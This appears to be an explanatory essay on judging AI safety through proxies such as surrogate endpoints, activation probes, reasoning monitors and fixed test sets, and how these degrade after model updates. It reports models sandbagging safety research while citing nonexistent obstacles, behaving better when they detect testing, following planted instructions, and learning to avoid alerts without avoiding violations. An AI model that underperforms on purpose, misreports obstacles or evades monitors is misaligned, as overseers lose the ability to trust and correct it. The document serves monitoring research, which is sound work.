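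*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) makes this argument with a graph of two straight lines with different slopes, and gives a plausible medical example. In a trial of the drug finasteride, fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade. When a surrogate counts dangerous and mostly harmless cases together, a treatment can lower the count by removing the harmless ones. Alerts from an automatic filter also mix dangerous and mostly harmless cases.

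Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. To show that a treatment changes the true outcome, researchers need the data that the surrogate was meant to replace. They also can't strictly prove the equation, because a study may find no remaining effect only because it was too small. Even a surrogate that meets the criteria can produce the surrogate paradox, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, but the requirement is still a useful statement of what an operator hopes is true.

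### Association across patients and across trials

Later researchers mostly estimated how well a surrogate predicted the outcome, rather than asking whether it was perfect. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain why researchers have to do this at two levels. At the patient level, they check whether patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes. At the trial level, they check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The usual trial-level measure is R², the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that is explained by their effects on the surrogate.

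In breast cancer, a surrogate can predict outcomes well for individual patients but poorly across trials. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery, and those in whom the surgeon then finds no remaining cancer have had a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had this response faced less than half the risk of a later recurrence or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so knowing that a new drug produced more complete responses barely helped researchers predict whether it would prevent more recurrences. In one type of breast cancer, the time patients live without the disease returning was a much better surrogate, with an R² of 0.85 against overall survival.

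Confounding is one reason for such gaps. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, so the two correlate even if changing one would not change the other. Long coding sessions could have the same effect, since they give the agent more chances both to trigger the filter and to exceed its permissions. Randomising who gets the treatment doesn't solve this. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* points out that unmeasured factors can still affect both the surrogate and the outcome in a randomised trial.

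Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason a surrogate stops predicting survival may be that doctors act on it. If patients without a complete response then get stronger treatment, they may survive as long as the other patients, and even a surrogate that once predicted survival perfectly will stop doing so. An operator who restricts sessions with many alerts creates the same problem. The company should log each intervention. Otherwise, it may conclude that a good monitor is useless when staff interventions had changed the outcomes.

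The relationship between a proxy and the outcome it stands in for can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Doctors had gained more effective drugs to use after progression, so a delay in progression no longer predicted survival as well.

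### Accelerated approval

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before anyone has established how well it works. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions if their effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial finds no benefit. Some manufacturers were slow to start these trials or let them stall. In its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA says it generally intends to withhold accelerated approval until the trial has begun enrolling patients.

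Accelerated approvals of cancer drugs have a mixed record. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) examined 90 of them from 2012 to 2020. Of these, 51 had a verified benefit, 16 had been withdrawn and 23 were still awaiting confirmation. Only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival, so at least 24 of the verified benefits were something other than longer survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) similarly found a significant change in overall survival in only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Some of the other drugs may improve patients' quality of life, but researchers can also confirm one surrogate with another.

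According to the FDA, successful confirmation of a cancer drug typically takes about three years. Withdrawal can take longer. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) covers 23 withdrawn US approvals that had relied on trials without a comparison group. These approvals lasted five years on average, and one lasted ten. Of 67 US drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed their deadlines.

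An operator could release an update on similar terms. The company with the coding agent might release an update after a good proxy reading only if the direct test has already started, and automatically restore the old version if no result arrives by a fixed date. Without an automatic deadline, a provisional approval tends to continue by default. Restoring an old model is much easier than withdrawing a drug, so the company has less excuse for delay.

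### Five conditions for a property that wears

A drug trial tests one known treatment, whereas a deployed model changes in several ways at once, and some of those changes also affect the monitor. Adapting the medical evidence to deployed models suggests five conditions for using a proxy instead of the direct test.

1. The proxy responds to the same cause that wears the property. Complaints about the coding agent might rise because it takes more unauthorised actions, or because the company made the complaint button easier to find. To tell these apart, the company can make a test copy of the agent less safe, for instance by deleting its instructions about permissions, and check that the proxy and the direct measurement both move. It should also change something harmless, such as the agent's writing style, and check that the proxy stays where it was.

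2. The proxy responds to every important route of wear. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. Cholesterol was a fair guide to heart deaths and a poor one to deaths overall. The evidence an operator needs is a list of routes, including new weights, edited instructions, new tools, longer sessions and new jailbreaks, with a staged test of each. The share that the proxy can detect is its coverage. No list includes the routes that nobody has thought of, and Fleming and DeMets considered unanticipated effects the most important reason for surrogates to fail.

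3. The proxy moves before the property crosses its limit. Suppose the agent's rate rises by one a month from 12 towards its limit of 20. If customers take two months to complain and staff need another month to investigate, complaints must rise noticeably while the rate is still 17. An automatic monitor could do better because it covers all the traffic. If it catches three quarters of violations in 10 million turns a month, its correct alerts would rise from about 900 to 1,275 by that point, far more than chance would explain. The evidence here is a set of dated records, from real or staged wear, that show when the proxy crossed its alarm level and when the direct test crossed the limit.

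4. The relation survives model updates. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* compares statins, which lower both cholesterol and cardiovascular deaths, with combined hormone replacement therapy, which lowers cholesterol but increases cardiac events. Years of good results with statins would have been misleading about hormones. An operator should run the proxy and the direct test on several versions of the model and check that the same proxy reading goes with about the same violation rate on each. Evidence from small updates says little about a new model with a different way of reasoning.

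5. Nobody trains or selects on the proxy. If the company builds ten candidate updates and releases the one with the fewest alerts, it may partly be choosing the one whose violations the monitor misses. Training on the proxy can do more damage, since the model may learn to avoid alerts without avoiding violations. The company can check its training data, reward signals and release decisions for any use of the proxy. It can also keep a second measurement that the developers never see and investigate if the two begin to diverge.

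A proxy that fails one of these conditions may still be worth watching, but a safe reading from it is weaker evidence. For example, a rise in alerts is a reason to investigate even if the monitor covers only half the ways the model's safety can degrade.

### A proxy for one of two causes

A simple model shows how a proxy can meet these conditions for years and then stop. Let L be the loss of safety that an update causes, measured as the change in violations per 100,000 turns, and suppose that L = L1 + L2. L1 comes from careless file edits, which the proxy tracks perfectly. L2 comes from misuse of credentials, which has no effect on the proxy. The two vary independently from one update to the next, so the correlation between the proxy and the total loss is

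correlation = √[variance of L1 / (variance of L1 + variance of L2)]

If the variances are 9 and 1, the correlation is √(9/10), or about 0.95, which most operators would be happy with. Then the vendor starts releasing updates that mainly expand what the agent can do with tools. The variance of careless edits falls to 1 and that of credential misuse rises to 9, so the correlation drops to √(1/10), or about 0.32.

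The proxy hasn't changed. It still tracks careless edits perfectly, so it would pass any check in which staff planted careless edits.

The difference between the two kinds of update is large when the agent is near its limit. Suppose its rate is 17 and the proxy doesn't move after an update. If L2 follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance that the update pushed the rate above 20 anyway is about 1 in 700 with the old kind of update and 1 in 6 with the new kind.

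The company also might not see the problem in its records. If it pooled 20 old updates with two new ones, it could expect an overall correlation of about 0.91. It should therefore examine each new kind of update separately, even though it will have few examples at first.

### Why the update is the unit of evidence

A company can use a million conversations with one version of a model to measure precisely whether conversations with more alerts contain more violations. But to find out whether an update that lowers alerts also lowers violations, it has to compare updates, and it may have only five to compare.

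In their 2000 paper, Buyse and colleagues faced this problem with four trials of ovarian cancer drugs, which included 1,194 patients in total. In the two largest trials, the correlation between time to progression and survival was 0.94, with a margin of error of about 0.01. But four trials were too few to estimate the trial-level relationship, however many patients they included, so the researchers treated each hospital centre in the two largest trials as a separate unit, which gave them 50 units in all.

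An operator could also compare an update's effect across customers, which would help if the update affected some uses of the agent more than others. However, every customer would have received the same new weights, so the comparison couldn't show how the proxy would behave under a different change.

A correlation estimated from only a few updates is quite uncertain. If the proxy and the direct test have a correlation of 0.95 across five updates, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to almost 1. With 20 updates, it runs from 0.88 to 0.98. Both intervals apply to future updates only if those updates resemble past ones, which they did not in the two-cause example.

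More simply, the company could count how often the proxy moved in the right direction. Five successes in five updates would show, with 95% confidence, only that the proxy is right at least 55% of the time. Showing that it is right at least 90% of the time would take about 30 successes in a row. Buyse and colleagues also argue that differences between trials increase confidence in a surrogate if the relationship holds across them, so an operator would probably learn more from five dissimilar updates than from ten minor revisions.

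Operators have two advantages over medical researchers. A trial patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so, as Weir and Taylor explain, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. Operators can run the old and new models on the same recorded task and compare both the alerts and the violations. They can also create extra versions of a model, including deliberately less safe ones, which would be unethical with patients. Neither method fully replaces experience with real updates, because replayed tasks need simulated tool responses and a deliberately damaged model may fail differently from one that degrades in use.

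### When a correct ranking is enough

These conditions may seem stricter than everyday work requires. Operators often only need to choose between versions, and a proxy that ranks them correctly can help with that even if it can't be used to estimate the violation rate.

A ranking is enough to choose the safer of two updates when direct tests have shown that both are under the limit. It can also help the company decide which of six candidates to test directly first, or which sessions reviewers should read first. A reliable ranking combined with one direct test can also answer some questions about the violation rate. If a direct test has shown that the launch version is below 20 violations per 100,000 turns, and the proxy correctly ranks a new version as safer on the same traffic, the new version must be below 20 too.

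A ranking can show that the new version is less safe than the launch version, but not whether its rate is 13 or 30. The company needs the rate to decide whether to withdraw that version, whether a faster agent is worth a few more violations, and what to tell customers who ask how often the agent exceeds its permissions. A ranking is also insufficient when traffic changes, because even the safest available model may exceed the limit once customers give it longer jobs.

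A proxy's ranking of updates can be wrong for the same reasons as its estimate of the level. In the two-cause example, if both kinds of loss follow normal distributions, the update that scores better on the proxy is the safer of the two 90% of the time at first and 60% of the time after the variances reverse. An operator can reduce such errors by ignoring small differences in the proxy. Weir and Taylor describe a medical version of this rule, the surrogate threshold effect, defined as the smallest improvement in a surrogate that would justify predicting an improvement in the true outcome.

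Medical researchers disagree about how much to rely on surrogates even for early screening. Fleming and DeMets consider them useful in mid-stage trials for deciding which treatments deserve a large trial. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* warns against drawing conclusions from them even in preliminary trials if the only support is a high correlation within groups. For monitoring, Fleming and DeMets's position seems more practical, as long as the operator also directly tests some of the versions that look safe. A version wrongly marked as risky wastes a direct test, but an unsafe version wrongly marked as safe reaches customers if nobody checks it.

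Using a proxy to choose between versions also breaks the condition that nobody selects on the proxy. Once the company has picked the candidate with the fewest alerts, that low count is no longer independent evidence that the candidate is safe. The company needs to test the chosen version directly, or at least check it with a different proxy that played no part in the choice.

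## Signals from inside the model and from its written reasoning

The model produces two signals that could serve as this second proxy. A probe can read the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and a monitor can read the reasoning that many models write before they act. Both can give earlier and more specific warnings than complaints or session lengths, but updating the model can make either less accurate.

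### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To build a probe, engineers run labelled prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer and fit a small classifier to separate categories such as harmful and harmless requests. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token and often averages these totals over all the tokens. A formula converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, and the operator raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold.

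Probes add little compute because they read activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates the compute for a model with 27 billion weights, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each. A linear probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. Using a second model of the same size to monitor the first would take roughly 54 billion operations per token, about 140,000 times as many. An operator can therefore run a probe on every turn.

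*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Accuracy improved further when the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain 8%, although the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that now run in Gemini.

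The main difficulty was that existing probes did badly when the inputs changed, particularly when prompts became longer. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 are harmful, averaging scores over the whole prompt nearly hides them. One new design uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, and it handled long prompts better. But the probes also needed varied training data to work well on other kinds of input, and they didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. For the coding company, longer sessions could therefore both raise the violation rate and weaken an ordinary probe.

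These probes also read only the user's input, so they can show that dangerous requests have become more common, but not whether the model has started to comply with them.

A probe's weights are meaningful only for the model it was trained on, because another model may use the activation at the same position for something else. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. On their main tasks, the transferred probes did no better than chance. Updating a model changes it less than replacing it with a different one, but the change can still be large enough to affect the probe.

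### How updates affect probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B (roughly 2 and 7 billion weights), then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. The probes had four tasks, which were to detect harmful requests, detect high-stakes situations, detect personal information, and distinguish requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them.

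Duan applied twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning. Six used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and in three of those six Duan then merged the extra weights into the model. The seventh used QLoRA, which trains the extra weights on top of a quantized model.

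With six layers and five probes per layer, the design had 2,880 combinations, or cells. Gemma had no public version for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520.

Duan measured each probe's accuracy by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and a failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

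| Update | Median change in AUC | Cells with a large drop | Cells that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact definition of a large drop. When Duan varied the cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, quantization stayed below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning stayed above 35%.

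The frequency of large drops also varied widely between monitors, from 57% of cells for the privacy probes to 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These figures include quantization, which made up a third of the cells and rarely did any damage. Duan's totals imply that after fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of privacy cells had a large drop, compared with at most 12% of refusal cells. The privacy figure may be high partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which is what the privacy probes detect.

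The evidence is weaker than the 2,520 cells suggest, because they come from only 21 updated models. Merging the LoRA weights made almost no difference to which probes failed, so there were effectively about eight distinct fine-tunes. Duan's 40–47% confidence interval for LoRA is probably much too narrow because it assumes that the 720 cells are independent. Repeating the safety fine-tune with three random seeds gave similar results, so a single odd training run is unlikely to explain them. But both models are small, all the probes are linear, and the high-stakes monitor used synthetic prompts written from templates. Leaving that monitor out raises the large-drop rates after fine-tuning to 48–59%.

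The ranking of monitors may not hold in other settings either. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on the same refusal dataset and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary linear probes lost 0.05–0.08 of AUC on average, whereas Duan's refusal probes typically lost 0.01 or less. An operator therefore can't rely on Duan's result to show that another refusal probe will still work after the next fine-tune.

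### Repairing a probe without new labels

When a probe performs worse after a model is updated, the information it used is usually still in the model. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

Suppose a probe uses only the first of two activations because harmful requests raise that one. After fine-tuning, harmful requests raise the first activation a little and the second a lot. The old probe then poorly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but a new probe that relies mostly on the second activation might work as well as the old one used to.

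Duan's repair takes advantage of this. The operator runs the same prompts, which need no labels, through the old and new models to get a pair of activation lists for each prompt. The operator then fits a map that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the original probe to the converted activations.

In a separate set of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair and the method repaired all of the other 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or rose back above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. Typical results were much better. Repaired privacy probes had an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the method seems to depend on a real correspondence between the two models.

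Duan also trained a predictor to estimate which probes an update will damage, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. When an operator has time to recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor can find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods. Duan recommends it for deciding which probes to check first, but not as a replacement for checking them.

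The repair requires activations from both versions of the model. The coding company gets its model from a vendor, so unless the vendor shares activations, only the vendor can build or repair the probe. The company could at least ask whether the vendor repairs the probe after each update.

Even a repaired probe is only a proxy. All four of Duan's monitors used labels that described the prompt, not what the model did. If fine-tuning made a model stop refusing dangerous requests, the refusal probe could still separate dangerous requests from safe ones. In a small check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's responses lost about 0.08 AUC, compared with 0.03 for probes that read the prompts. Probes that measure behaviour more directly may therefore need more frequent repair.

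### Probes that carry over between models

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid this dependence on one model by changing the probe's input. They ran a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors, through every model, then described each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. For example, a text might be 40 degrees from the first anchor and 75 degrees from the second. The same texts can resemble each other in two models whose activations are completely different, so a probe trained on these angles can work on both. Setting it up on a new model takes one pass over the anchors and no labels.

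In the main safety test, six models answered prompts from two datasets, and a separate safety classifier labelled the answers. Probes trained and tested on the same model had AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on the two datasets. The probe that had transferred best among the other models had AUCs of 0.864 and 0.836 when applied to a new one. Across all the tasks, which also included trivia and mathematics, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUC above chance.

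The results were less consistent on model families the researchers had excluded from the original pool. On one of the safety datasets, AUC fell to 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B, although these models gave so few unsafe answers that both estimates are uncertain. A transferred probe to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct did no better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B, even though the model contained the relevant information: a probe trained directly on it reached about 0.78. An operator without labelled examples could not have detected this failure.

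Anchored probes seem more useful for updates to a single model. After the refusal fine-tuning, ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.08–0.10 AUC, while anchored probes that combined several layers lost 0.03–0.04. On Qwen2.5-7B, the anchored probes lost at most 0.012. Single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones in several of the 7B tests, so much of the benefit probably comes from combining layers.

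### From a good AUC to a useless alarm

A high AUC means that a probe usually ranks harmful examples above harmless ones. But an operator needs to know how many harmful examples the probe catches at a threshold that flags no more than reviewers can handle, and the AUC may be a poor measure of that.

Suppose the coding company has 1,000 harmless sessions. In 50 of them, customers legitimately ask the agent to handle passwords, and the probe scores these sessions higher than any real violation. It scores the other 950 lower than any violation. Each violation therefore outranks 95% of harmless sessions, and the AUC is 0.95. If the company can review only 1% of harmless sessions, it has to set the threshold among the scores of the 50 password sessions. Every violation scores below that threshold, so the alarm catches none of them.

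In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found a similar failure in a test of AI agents. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing planted malicious instructions, and a probe then predicted whether the agent would follow them. The agent attempted each case ten times. The probe had an AUC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But with a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe.

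Part of this gap comes from calculating the AUC over attempts and the alarms over cases. A second probe, which read only the last token, had an AUC of 0.80 when Gao ranked whole cases, but caught 2 of the 38. At a threshold intended for 10% false alarms, it caught 20 but raised false alarms in 14 (19%) of the 75 cases that included safe attempts. The threshold had met its target on the calibration data, so the test cases must have differed in a way that affected the scores.

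Counting false alarms by attempt or by turn can also hide much of the reviewers' workload. If each of ten safe attempts has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of ordinary traffic. If the coding company's probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, about 5% of harmless 50-turn sessions would trigger an alarm, assuming independent turns.

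Setting a strict threshold also requires many harmless examples. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among independent harmless cases. By the rule of three, the operator needs about 60 cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. In Gao's test of a web-browsing agent, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, but Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration.

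Adding activations to a text-only monitor clearly helped in two of Gao's other tests. In one, the share of high-stakes inputs caught at the 5% threshold rose from 38% to 64%. In the other, where the monitor predicted refusals, the share rose from 61% to 72%. Neither monitor reached the 80% Gao had wanted. All four tests used small models, and the one with malicious instructions had only 38 unsafe cases, below its planned minimum of 40. The tests show that a good AUC isn't sufficient, but they don't measure how often probes fail in deployment.

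The probe with the highest AUC can be the worse monitor. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on low false-alarm rates, its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. The same approach made detection much worse at the 5% threshold, so it isn't a dependable fix.

This problem also affects the evidence on updates. In Duan's experiment, the median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUC, well short of a large drop. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of high-stakes prompts the probes caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Duan's large-drop rates may therefore understate how often an update would damage a real alarm. Detection can also fall more than AUC when a probe is transferred. In one of Bakker and Louizos's additional safety tests, transfer reduced AUC from 0.998 to 0.890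 and detection at a 10% false-alarm rate from 99.5% to 76%. After an update, the operator should check detection at the threshold it uses.

### Written reasoning as a proxy

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A monitor, usually another language model, can check this reasoning for signs of a coming violation. If the coding agent logs in with a colleague's credentials, the login may look ordinary in the action log, but the agent might have written in its reasoning that its own account lacks permission.

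A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so on a difficult task it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. Its written reasoning therefore shows some of the work behind its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, recommended that developers monitor this reasoning alongside other safety methods. The paper also acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, and warned that future models' reasoning might be harder to monitor.

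Later tests supported the recommendation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It also found that an operator could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which would have similar capability and be easier to monitor but use more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's answers also improved monitoring.

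These results suggest that the length of the reasoning is worth tracking. If the coding agent's typical reasoning shrinks by half after an update, the company has an inexpensive warning that its monitor may be missing more. The new version may simply be more efficient, so the company would have to test the monitor to find out.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Training on any other proxy creates the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges a trade-off in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It notes that supervising a model's reasoning steps could improve safety, and that future research may support doing so even if monitors then learn less from the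 text.

A change in architecture could have a similar effect by letting a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes tracking this through opaque serial depth, roughly the number of computing steps a model can take in a row without producing readable text. Companies would work with outside evaluators to publish verified reports covering all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. The evaluators could rely on staff interviews and a channel for whistleblowers, so the companies wouldn't have to reveal their designs. Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning could stay hidden, but a model might not use all of that capacity.

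### How monitorability wears

Monitorability, or how reliably monitors can catch unsafe behaviour, can decline gradually like any other safety property, but most of the decline probably happens when a new model replaces an old one.

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI systems might change. AISI then began tracking the properties that monitoring depends on, and in December Taylor and colleagues reported that these properties had weakened. This is important evidence because AISI works outside the companies that build the models and set out its expectations before it collected the results.

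OpenAI's figures for one such property, chain-of-thought controllability, changed very quickly. This property is how often a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model can't easily choose what its reasoning reveals. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI considered encouraging. The accompanying study also found that one common form of training reduced controllability more than tenfold.

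Later models scored much higher. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the score was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. These three figures are for reasoning of similar length, but the March figure is for longer reasoning, which tends to lower the score, so it isn't directly comparable. Even without it, an operator who had expected reasoning models to keep scoring as low as the early ones would have been wrong within a few releases.

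Controllability is itself a proxy for monitorability. It measures how well a model can control its reasoning when asked, and the model may rarely do so in ordinary use. But the rise in controllability makes favorable safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on its reasoning, some of the drop could be because the monitor missed more misalignment.

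OpenAI has also found a problem that its monitors missed, according to a company account quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that the model abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag misalignment. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in how they were described. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. This test revealed a difference that reading the reasoning had mostly missed, though one researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

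OpenAI reported that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Mowshowitz expects reasoning monitors to lose most of their value where it matters, but accepts that monitors which read both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage. That seems a good reason to keep using these monitors, as long as operators don't treat reasoning with no warning signs as proof of safe behaviour.

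The company with the coding agent can measure this kind of decline by checking what share of staged violations its monitor catches on each new version. If that share falls from 75% to 50%, 9 correct alerts would suggest about 18 real violations instead of 12. The true number may be higher still, because a model that staff told to break a rule may write about it more openly than one that breaks a rule unprompted.

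## Fixed test sets as a guide to behaviour in use

The company would probably stage those violations from a written list and rerun the same list on every version of the model. That list would be a fixed test set, the most common proxy for how safely a model behaves in use.

Fixed test sets are good at showing whether a known fault has come back. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents attack infrastructure outside their task, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. After pausing a long-running model, OpenAI turned the model's failures into new tests before restoring limited access.

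A fixed set also makes small changes easier to detect, because both versions face the same tasks. Suppose the old version of the coding agent fails 30 of 1,000 tasks and the new one fails 45. If the company drew a fresh 1,000 tasks for each version, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 13. Now suppose both versions faced the same tasks and 20 of the failures were shared, so that only the old version failed 10 tasks and only the new one failed 25. If the two were equally safe, those 35 tasks should split roughly evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 60.

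A score on a fixed test set measures performance only on the tasks in that set. A set of challenging prompts predicted the direction of large changes in production only 54% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Even when test tasks closely resemble real work, a model may behave differently on them.

### Lower scores in the test than in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in real use. In tests of this kind, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. For real use, they took decisions that depended on a similar distinction from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They defined the gap as the difference between the success rates in the test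 and in production.

All six models did worse in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They also showed far more evaluation awareness there (recognition that they were being tested). Their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6–23.5% of production cases.

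Recognising the test doesn't seem to have been enough to cause the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. When they also told it what the evaluation was for, its success rate changed substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

The models' guesses about what was being tested fit this explanation. The test was about respecting warnings, and attempts in which the model worked this out succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% overall. Some models instead guessed that the test was about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Those attempts succeeded only 22.8% of the time. An agent should ignore planted instructions, so it makes some sense that a model would ignore a genuine warning it mistook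 for an attacker's text.

A model's score could therefore rise just because the model got better at guessing the objective. Suppose every attempt involves one of these two guesses, with the success rates above. If a new version guesses correctly 70% of the time instead of 50%, its score rises from 42% to 50%, even if it treats warnings in real work exactly as before.

The test in this study underestimated how well the models would do in production, which is the safer direction for an error. It was still of some use for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that those that scored better in the test tended to do better in production. But the study covered only six models, and the matching was approximate. The production warnings may have been clearer, in which case a gap would appear even if no model ever suspected a test. *A framework for eval awareness* distinguishes a test's failure to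 resemble deployment from a model's recognition that it is being tested, since the first can happen without the second. The experiment with stated objectives is stronger evidence that a model's beliefs affect its score, though it doesn't establish how much of the gap they explain.

### When awareness makes a model look safer

Other models have behaved better when they had reason to think someone was testing or watching them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The study took a few days and used only one environment,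 and the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't directly contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

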